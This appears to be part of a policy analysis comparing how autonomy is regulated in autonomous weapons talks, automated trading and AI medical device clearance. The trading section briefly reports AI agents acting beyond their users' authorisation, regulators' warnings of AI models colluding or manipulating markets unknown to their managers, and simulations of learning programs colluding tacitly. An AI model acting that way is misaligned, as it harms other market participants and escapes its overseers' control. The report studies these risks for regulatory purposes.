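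Each state would also conduct the review itself, and the review would assess legality. Lawyers can find that a modified gun complies with the laws of war without asking whether it has become more autonomous than anyone intended. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol that contains Article 36, stated that each country would conduct these reviews according to its own obligations.

States removed a clause that would have affected old stocks more directly. The December draft would have barred them from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could have kept a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have had to destroy those when they no longer needed them. In the final week the group deleted this provision, by then paragraph 34, and Cuba, Chile, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the deletion.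 The bans on unlawful use stayed and still matter, but they give governments less reason to check the weapons they already hold.

### The ICRC's limits and the practice behind them

The ICRC took many of its proposed limits from what armed forces already do. Besides the supervision and distance from civilians already mentioned, the ICRC notes in its position paper that current autonomous weapons typically attack missiles, radars and warships, and that many stay in one place. It doesn't consider these precautions sufficient.

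The treaty the ICRC wants would turn such habits into rules. It would ban some autonomous weapons outright. Users could aim the rest only at objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The limits on time, area and supervision would also apply.

The restriction to objects that are military by nature is stricter than the laws of war require. A bus full of soldiers can be a lawful target, but only while it carries them. A weapon that detects buses by their shape might strike an hour later, when schoolchildren are on board. A tank is still a military object an hour later, so a commander who launches a weapon against tanks can be more confident that the eventual target will be lawful. Whether a person will be a lawful target is even harder to predict, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded between the launch and the strike.

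By July 2026 the group's draft no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to military objects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the text was significantly undermined by this change and by the lack of any ban on targeting people. It proposed outlawing autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase taken almost unchanged from the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC was asking states to treat drones that seek out people the way many of them already treat anti-personnel mines.

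When limits are based on present practice, a government whose own forces already observe them can't easily call them unworkable. Limits on targets and areas also give civilians some protection when supervision fails, because a gun that fires only over empty sea is less likely to kill a civilian even if its operator is asleep.

A treaty modelled on existing weapons could approve their weak supervision along with their precautions, a danger Bode and Watts warned about in air defence. The ICRC guards against this by asking for effective supervision and timely intervention. Phalanx might not meet that standard in automatic mode, and a navy that depends on it would have a strong reason to oppose the rule or seek an exemption.

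Military practice also changes. The ICRC cites Scharre and Horowitz's 2015 paper as a source on human-supervised defensive systems, and it warns that militaries are now developing offensive weapons and widening the range of targets. A limit justified only by current practice loses its justification when that practice changes. The argument about the bus avoids this problem because the bus would be just as hard to classify even if every army attacked vehicles based on their shape.

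The ICRC holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, so the user must be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari objects that the law requires an attacker to verify the particular object. Even if rocket launchers are lawful targets in general, the vehicle a sensor has just detected could be an ice-cream van. Only the weapon can check that after launch, so a strict rule that people must make every legal determination would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not accept.

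This is a good objection to the ICRC's account of who makes the legal judgment, but a weaker one to the limits themselves. If the machine has to tell a launcher from a van, there is more reason to use it only where there are no vans. Present practice is therefore a reasonable source for limits on targets and places, but a poor guide to supervision, because the record of air defence mostly shows what to avoid.

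Czechia had pointed to the same kinds of weapon as the ICRC, but wanted to keep them outside the description. Both can say that supervised defensive systems have worked under restrictions. The ICRC sees this as a reason to make the restrictions compulsory, while a state seeking an exemption can argue that it shows no new rule is needed. The ICRC's argument is stronger, because if the restrictions made the weapons acceptable, an exemption that does not require them loses its justification.

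### The Review Conference of November 2026

The September report created no new obligations. It proposed that the CCW's Review Conference, a meeting of all the treaty's members, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how to continue. At a preparatory meeting later that month, Russia supported more talks but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It wanted the members to start negotiating a protocol and warned that another mandate only to discuss the issue would settle nothing, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

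In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, proposed negotiating a treaty, with fifteen days of meetings in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted to finish in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reported that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October, and took this as a sign of broad support for controls.

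The conference ran a day over and agreed on 21 November to a two-year mandate to draft an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Most states favoured a binding agreement, but some countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to accept one, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

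That open question is likely to affect how older weapons are treated. A state can tolerate a broad definition that covers its ships' guns if the document isn't binding. If the instrument becomes a treaty, the state has more reason to use the flexibility in paragraph 25(c) to ask that those guns be excluded. The states that want the strongest legal force may therefore have to accept the most exemptions, unless they leave the CCW and write a treaty without the main owners of these weapons, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997.

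## Automated trading: autonomy accepted first and limited after failures

Computers first carried orders to the market, then calculated what to buy or sell, and eventually made the decision and traded within fractions of a second. Financial regulators never held a debate like the one in Geneva about where autonomy begins, and no major regulator appears to have ever ruled that a machine could make trading decisions. Limits came later, mostly after expensive failures, and nearly all of them apply to orders and prices, regardless of whether a person or a machine chose the trade.

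### From carrying orders to making decisions

In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange introduced DOT, a system that sent small orders electronically from brokers' offices to the trading floor. A person still decided what to buy, and another person on the floor still completed the trade.

In the 1980s, large investors went further with program trading, using computers to work out trades in baskets of shares and sending the orders together through DOT. In one popular strategy, portfolio insurance, a pension fund chose the most it was willing to lose and used a formula to calculate how many stock-index futures to sell as prices fell. If prices kept falling, it sold more. Staff often placed these orders themselves, but the formula determined what they sold.

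On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage loss. A presidential commission found that portfolio insurers had sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day. Economists disagree about how much of the crash this selling explains, because foreign markets with little program trading also fell sharply.

In 1988 American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halted all trading for an hour or more if the Dow fell far enough. The New York exchange also began closing its routing system to some program traders after a 50-point move in a day. It later replaced that restriction with a milder one, which it dropped in 2007. The circuit breakers, which apply to both people and programs, are still in use in a revised form.

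Some later rules encouraged automation. In the late 1990s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, began penalising dealers who traded ahead of their customers' orders. Dealers automated their trades to avoid the fines, according to an industry paper from IQPC, and a trader who had handled 20 stocks could now handle more than 100. In 2005 the SEC prohibited bypassing the best price quoted on any exchange, but only if a computer could trade at that price immediately. Futures trading also moved from trading floors to data centres. By 2020, 96 per cent of it was electronic, according to *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), a notice from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator.

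The SEC approved exchange rules and broker registrations, but brokers and investors did not need its approval for the programs they connected to the exchanges.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In a joint investigation, SEC and CFTC staff traced the crash to one large sale made when traders were already nervous. An investment manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. At 2:32 p.m. it started a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

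The same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, entering some orders by hand and using programs based on price and time as well as volume. In May it gave one program nearly the whole job. The firm increased autonomy without using better technology, and no rule required it to tell anyone.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, largely to one another. Every resale counted as volume, so the selling program sped up. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, a program set to sell 9 per cent of volume raises its sales from 900 a minute to 3,600, even if no new buyer has appeared. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

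Gordon (2010) reported in *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* that the index fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, while the program kept selling until it finished, about 20 minutes after it started.

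Some individual shares fell further. Many automated traders had stopped trading when they reached their own risk limits, and some of the remaining sell orders were matched with placeholder bids as low as one cent, at which no dealer had expected to trade. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier.

The CME disputed the emphasis on one seller. In a statement quoted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9 per cent of the volume while they traded. The percentage is a weak defence, because the firm had told the program to sell 9 per cent of the volume, and resales were inflating that volume. *The Flash Crash*, a study using the exchange's own trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much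 as they had on the three days before. Programs that each behaved as usual could still cause a crash together. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, and said his automated fake orders had contributed to the fall. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing fake orders.

According to the SEC Historical Society, the staff's general lesson was that one large automated sale can move prices violently in a stressed market, especially when the program sells without regard to price. The staff did not suggest that anyone should have approved the algorithm beforehand.

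### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's failure began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

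Power Peg contained a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, since nobody used it any more. The old code stayed on the servers and could still run, but it would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The programmers reused the flag, an on/off setting, that had once activated Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the new code, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. The SEC had approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, but nobody outside Knight had to examine the code.

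When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

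Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced a penalty of $12 million, about 2.6 per cent of the loss, in its first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

People had chances to prevent this or stop it sooner. Before the opening, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts. Soon after trading began, senior staff saw huge positions building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Then the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

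The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected $2 million limit would have stopped the router almost at once, without having to detect anything about Power Peg.

In 2012 SMARS was sending orders by itself, as Knight had long allowed, so its autonomy had not increased. A review of only what was new would have examined the new code, which worked. The SEC found that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter, so requiring a review whenever old code changed might have caught the fault seven years earlier.

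### The controls and what each one acts on

Knight broke the market access rule, which was already in force. The SEC had proposed it in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, and adopted it that November. It requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. A broker must also review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule, after an assessment that mostly listed existing controls and did not cover the possibility of a fault inside SMARS. Nine months before the failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data to generate live quotes. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could also send mistaken orders.

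Trading pauses are triggered by price moves. Under the first version, adopted within weeks of the Flash Crash, trading in an S&P 500 stock stopped for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. According to Gordon, about 30 of those stocks had fallen that far on 6 May. In 2013 exchanges began replacing this rule with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a stock's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses. Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300, many in funds that hold baskets of shares, and they made those funds harder to price.

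The European Union went further in MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, which has applied since 2018. A firm must tell its regulator that it trades by algorithm, but it doesn't need approval for each algorithm. It must test algorithms before use and again after substantial updates, keep a kill function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders, and assess its own systems every year.

| Control | What it acts on | Whether it could have helped at Knight |
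|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Orders, before they reach an exchange | Yes, if Knight had connected its limits |
| Pauses and price bands | The price of a stock | Only where prices moved far enough |
| MiFID II order limits | Orders, including repeated automatic ones | Yes |
| MiFID II kill function | Orders not yet executed | Yes, once somebody decided to use it |
| MiFID II testing | The algorithm | Yes, if the tests had included the old code |
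| MiFID II annual self-assessment | The firm's algorithms and controls | Perhaps, but Knight's own reviews missed the fault |

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A soft block warns the trader, who may carry on. A hard block stops the order, and a trader may not override it, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has reviewed the limit itself. ESMA had studied these controls after a flash crash in Nordic markets in May 2022. A trader at Citigroup in London had meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares, but entered one worth $444 billion and dismissed the warnings. Citigroup's controls blocked part of the order, and its algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. A hard limit would have given better protection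 than the human approval the trade received.

MiFID II also treats human approval differently from the Pentagon's directive, under which a weapon can escape senior review if an operator picks each target. Its definition, reproduced in the handbook entry *algorithmic trading* from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, covers trading in which a computer sets any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with "limited or no human intervention". According to ESMA, trading still meets the definition when a trader clicks "approve", because a computer has set the details. Only simple routing and processing are excluded. SMARS would not have been excluded, since splitting large orders counts as algorithmic trading.

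This makes the rule hard to evade by adding a token human step, but it also means that removing the human step does not change the firm's legal position. A program that needs a trader's consent for every order and one that trades alone all day both count as algorithmic trading, and the firm has the same duties for each.

### Small changes and the duty to test again

ESMA's guidance on retesting defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. Examples include new decision rules, new markets, a different data supplier, altered kill-switch settings and retraining a machine-learning component. The guidance also says firms should manage the risk that many small recalibrations, "when uncontrolled or unchecked", add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

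The warning would cover a trading model whose orders grow by 2 per cent at every weekly retraining, much like the drone whose patrol area grew by a tenth at each update. But it does not specify which earlier version to compare with, and firms make the comparison themselves. The examples also do not include removing a trader's approval step. Its removal might count under the broad definition, because it can change the risks, but a firm that checks its changes against the list of examples could miss it.

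### Why the CFTC dropped Regulation AT

The CFTC came closest to a detailed American rule on trading algorithms with Regulation AT, which its commissioners unanimously proposed in December 2015. The rule would have required certain automated trading firms to register, even if they held no customers' money, and would have prescribed risk controls for the trading firm, the broker that clears its trades, and the exchange. Firms would also have had to test and monitor their algorithms and give the CFTC their source code on request, without a subpoena.

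Trading firms and exchanges objected most strongly to the last demand, because a firm's code is often its main asset. They still opposed a revised version in 2016, which had two levels of controls instead of three. In June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that it rested on an unproven assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, and that it would have fixed a 2015 list of controls in law while technology continued to change.

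Tarbert's second argument is a good one against a fixed list, but it is much weaker against a duty to test, because the duty can stay the same while the tests improve. The two dissenters wanted to keep the useful parts. One of them, Rostin Behnam, thought required limits on messages could have prevented an episode in September and October 2019, when data traffic in one interest-rate future reportedly rose tenfold.

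The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) replaced Regulation AT. The principles require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, apply controls to every electronic order before it trades, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. They apply whether a person or a program enters the order. They do not cover the testing and monitoring of algorithms, as Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT Hello Electronic Trading Principles* noted when the CFTC first proposed them.

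The CFTC believed that exchanges were already dealing with "most, if not all" of the risks. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who voted for the principles, said they merely codified existing practice. Existing practice became the baseline, much as Bode and Watts describe in air defence, although here officials adopted it openly, after a 60-day public comment period. Better Markets, a campaign group, objected that the principles were too vague to enforce. The CFTC replied that it had already punished a clearing house for breaking similar ones.

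### AI agents under technology-neutral rules

An AI agent that trades shares is subject to rules written without such agents in mind. Some brokers are looking at agents that devise trading strategies and execute orders with varying degrees of human oversight, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, added agents as a new topic in its 2026 oversight report. The risks it lists include "Autonomy and Scope Creep", in which an agent acts without human validation or beyond what its user authorised, according to Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

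A firm can also increase an agent's autonomy by authorising it to do more. A broker might first let an agent suggest trades, then place orders that a trader approves, then trade alone up to a set amount. The agent never exceeds its authority, and none of these steps would by itself require a regulator's approval. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, record its actions and restrict what it can do, and where a person should check it. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that this creates no new requirements, because FINRA's rules are meant to be technology neutral.

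Other regulators have mostly taken the same approach. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing law applies to AI. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software with investors, and another that would have extended its technology standards for exchanges to the largest brokers. The FCA said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI. That August it reviewed firms' algorithmic trading controls, and Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* advises British firms to read ESMA's briefing alongside that review.

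ESMA expects national regulators to check how firms cover AI in their annual self-assessments, and it expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It also confirmed that the EU's AI Act does not currently treat AI-based trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year.

These rules would be hard to apply to an agent that writes its own strategies. Firms must test each strategy before using it, and ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a set objective. A firm whose agent invents a new approach each day may therefore have to run new tests daily. The firm could avoid this by treating the agent and everything it devises as a single strategy, but ESMA warns against lumping strategies together in that way.

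In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that AI models could push many firms into the same trades, or learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The models might also collude or manipulate a market without their managers intending or knowing about it.

### Collusion within the limits

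Experiments suggest that the warning about collusion is reasonable. In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello published a simulation in which separate learning programs set prices for two sellers. Each program chose among 15 prices by trial and error and remembered only the last round. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and could not communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over normal competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

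Dou, Goldstein and Ji later applied the idea to financial markets. In their simulation, several trading programs each learned how aggressively to trade on private information about an asset's value, alongside other investors and a dealer who set the price. These programs also learned to hold back, and they earned more than competing traders should. When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. When noise was high, they could not identify a rival's move, but they all learned to avoid aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses, with much the same result.

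Both experiments used simple programs that trained for a very long time in markets far more stable than real ones, so they don't show how common such collusion is. But they do show a harm that order limits would miss, because each order is small and plausibly priced, and no position comes near a cap. Testing each program alone would probably miss it too, since the behaviour depends on the other programs. Such collusion is also hard to prosecute under American antitrust law, which is based on agreements between competitors.

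Hard limits are still the best part of the trading model. They act at machine speed and work whatever the cause of the problem. A limit connected to Knight's trading system could have contained its loss even if no one understood the fault. Most of the damage in trading is financial, so capital limits can cap it in advance, and exchanges can sometimes cancel trades. For that kind of harm, a regulator can reasonably focus more on the orders than on how autonomously the program chose them.

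Almost everything a trading program does ends in an order with a price and a size, so a broker can put a limit at the point where orders leave. The approach depends on this feature, which few other activities share. An agent that also reads clients' files and writes to them can do harm that a limit on orders would not stop.

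## Medical devices: new products approved by their likeness to old ones

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear most moderate-risk medical devices before anyone can sell them, and it usually does so by comparing the new device with an older one. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices on the FDA's list up to 2023, of which 668 reached the market this way. Three went through full premarket approval, in which a company must show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective.

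### The law of 1976

Congress brought medical devices under general FDA review on 28 May 1976 and let devices already on sale stay on the market. Making a rival with nearly the same product run years of trials would have been unfair, so the law lets a company sell a new device that is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, called its predicate. The company notifies the FDA under section 510(k), which gave the route its name.

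A new device is substantially equivalent to an older one, called the predicate, if both have the same intended use and the new one either works in the same way or differs only in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it differs, the company must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate, but this is weak evidence that the new device is safe and effective if nobody ever tested the predicate.

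Companies have a strong reason to find a predicate. The FDA (2026) restated in a June order that any device not on sale before the 1976 date automatically falls into class III, the highest risk class, and needs full approval, however small its actual risk. A company can avoid this by naming a predicate or, since 1997, by asking the FDA to create a new device type through a route called De Novo. Competitors can then cite the first device of that type and use 510(k), which the FDA calls "less-burdensome".

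Congress had expected the riskiest old types of device to go through full approval eventually. But the FDA cleared another 228 class III devices through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, and congressional auditors concluded that the agency should reclassify them or require full approval.

### How small differences add up

The predicate can be more recent than 1976. It can be a product that the FDA cleared last year by comparison with another product, which had its own predicate. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how repeated clearances, each allowing slightly different materials, power sources or parts of the body, can make a technology very different from the original. The drone whose patrol area grew by a tenth at each update had the same problem. For medical devices, the problem is part of the law,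 which requires the reviewer to compare the device with a predecessor that the company picked.

The best-known case is the ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball in a metal socket. Its maker, DePuy, sold it in the United States without first testing it in a clinical trial, and recalled it in 2010 after many patients needed a second operation. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades.

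*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* did the same for meshes that surgeons use to support weak tissue. One mesh from before 1976 had 183 descendants. Of the eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each, two predated the law and six had no summary in the FDA's public database. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results and contained no clinical data. The FDA may have received more than it published, but outsiders can't check the evidence for the meshes from which so many others descend.

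### Recalls and recalled predicates

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, concluded that 510(k) could not work as a check on safety and effectiveness, because Congress had designed it to establish a new device's likeness to an old one. The institute recommended a new system that would combine evidence from before and after sale, but the FDA kept 510(k). The institute did not claim that devices on the market were generally unsafe, and it lacked the data to tell.

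Of 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that the FDA put in its most serious category, 80 involved 510(k) devices. Most devices take this route, so they would make up most recalls even if the route worked well. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared recall rates across 28,556 devices. About 97 per cent of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), yet companies recalled fully approved devices at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and at 7.3 times the rate for high-risk recalls. This does not show that lighter review is safer, because full approval is for devices such as implanted defibrillators, whose failure can kill.

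Kadakia and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing whether faults pass from one device to the next in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*. They started from 156 510(k) devices with recalls in the most serious category between 2017 and 2021. Devices whose predicates had had such a recall were more than six times as likely to have one as devices whose predicates had not. Some of this difference may reflect the kind of product, since infusion pumps fail more often than bandages regardless of their predicates. Even so, the study is the strongest evidence that a predicate's faults can pass to devices cleared by comparison with it.

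### AI devices descended from devices without AI

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next along a chain of predicates. The researchers considered this a safety concern, although they found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

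The FDA still clears new devices by comparing them to older ones. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. Together they relied on 141 different primary predicates, 50 of which did not use AI.

A predicate without AI can still be a fair comparison. If an older program measures a heart chamber with a fixed formula and a newer one uses a neural network, the same accuracy test can cover both. Both studies also rely on company disclosures, which are not always reliable. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, checked 119 devices and found that the marketing of 12.6 per cent claimed AI abilities at odds with the FDA clearance. More importantly for autonomy, a predecessor's lack of AI does not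 show whether a clinician checked its results.

### IDx-DR and the removal of the human reader

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have their eyes examined as often as they should. With IDx-DR, staff at an ordinary clinic take two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether the patient has "more than mild" disease. No clinician reads the photographs, but the system is autonomous only in that one function. A patient with a positive result sees an eye specialist, who decides on treatment.

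On 11 April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through De Novo, as the first device in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis with AI alone. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that provided the evidence. Abràmoff had founded the company that developed the device. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took better pictures, and three expert readers graded these to provide the correct answers for judging the device.

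Among the 819 people with usable results, the software found 173 of the 198 who had the disease. Its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, was 87.2 per cent after a statistical adjustment, against a target of 85. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, was 90.7 per cent, against a target of 82.5. Another 40 people had no complete expert grading, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent. An almost identical version had scored 97 per cent on laboratory images, so a company relying on laboratory results would have overstated how well the software would work for patients.

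Later systems can cite IDx-DR as their predicate. The FDA cleared EyeArt, a competitor, in August 2020. A later version of EyeArt has the first version as its predicate, as the consultancy Innolitics records, and also detects sight-threatening disease. In July 2026 the FDA cleared iPredict-DR, whose predicate was a 2021 version of IDx-DR that had relied on the 2018 trial (FDA 2026). The clearance letter still refers to devices on sale "prior to May 28, 1976".

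| System | People in the main trial | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (2018) | 900 enrolled, 819 analysed | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| AEYE-DS (2022) | 531 | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| iPredict-DR (2026) | 922 enrolled, 871 analysed | 85.6% | 91.8% |

Each company ran a new trial because the FDA attached conditions to the device type in 2018. According to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, every retinal diagnostic program needs clinical data on its accuracy, operator training and tests of whether that training works. This chain of approvals is much sounder than the mesh chain because the human reader was removed in a single, visible step, which the FDA treated as new.

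However, the conditions set no minimum accuracy. According to Innolitics, the sensitivity target was 85 per cent for IDx-DR and 82 per cent for AEYE-DS, though AEYE-DS also had a higher specificity target and easily passed both. If each new device were two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, sensitivity would fall from 87 per cent to 77 per cent in five generations. No such decline has occurred so far, and a fixed minimum would prevent it.

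### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The 2018 authorisation also required IDx to write a protocol stating how large a change in the software's specifications would need a new 510(k). In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans, which let a company make listed changes without a new application.

FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of the December 2024 version. In the plan's three parts, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a maker of eye-screening software might plan to retrain it on new photographs and promise to release the retrained version only if its sensitivity on a fixed set of test images stays above 85 per cent. A change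 outside the plan needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use.

The law also prevents these plans from speeding up predicate creep. When a competitor cites a device with a plan, the FDA compares the new device with the version it originally cleared, not the updated one. Few of the older systems in weapons or trading have a baseline this clear.

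Most makers of AI devices had not taken up the option of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to a study covering 2023 to 2025. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported the finding in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

### A conversational agent with a dose calculator as its predicate

In December 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an app for people with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. A doctor sets the treatment plan, including the rules for adjusting doses. Patients then report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by talking or typing to an agent, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company describes UpDoc as the first cleared medical software with a language model that patients use directly.

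Its predicate was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator with no conversational feature. Both fall under the legal device type "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", which covers software that estimates how well lungs work. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable" and does not mention a language model. The company submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

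UpDoc has little more autonomy over the dose than D-Nav had. D-Nav already told patients their next dose without a doctor approving each one, and UpDoc calculates the dose with fixed rules that the doctor configures. UpDoc adds a conversational agent, which can introduce errors. If the agent records a blood sugar reading of 250 as 150, the rules will work as designed but produce the wrong dose. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that there was still no device on the market that used generative AI in a regulated way, which is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's description unless only the dose calculation counts as regulated.

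UpDoc's change plan covers six kinds of update. Some are cosmetic, but others let the company raise the maximum dose a doctor can configure, or add carbohydrate counting and sliding scales for insulin. Every update must keep the dosing rules deterministic and leave "core clinical decision-making" unchanged. This requirement should stop the company from letting the language model set the dose. A new way of calculating mealtime insulin is harder to reconcile with the requirement, because it looks like a clinical decision.

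### Autonomy as a measure of risk

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), changes no policy, but it would make autonomy part of the risk assessment. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a grid whose two axes are the harm a wrong output could do and the device's autonomy. Autonomy has four levels: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. An agent that alone prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that alone starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

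Under such a grid, a company that removed the supervising clinician would move its product up a level even if the software stayed the same. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA also wants to judge whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do. Makers of devices that act in several steps might have to prove that the devices stop for a human check before doing anything irreversible.

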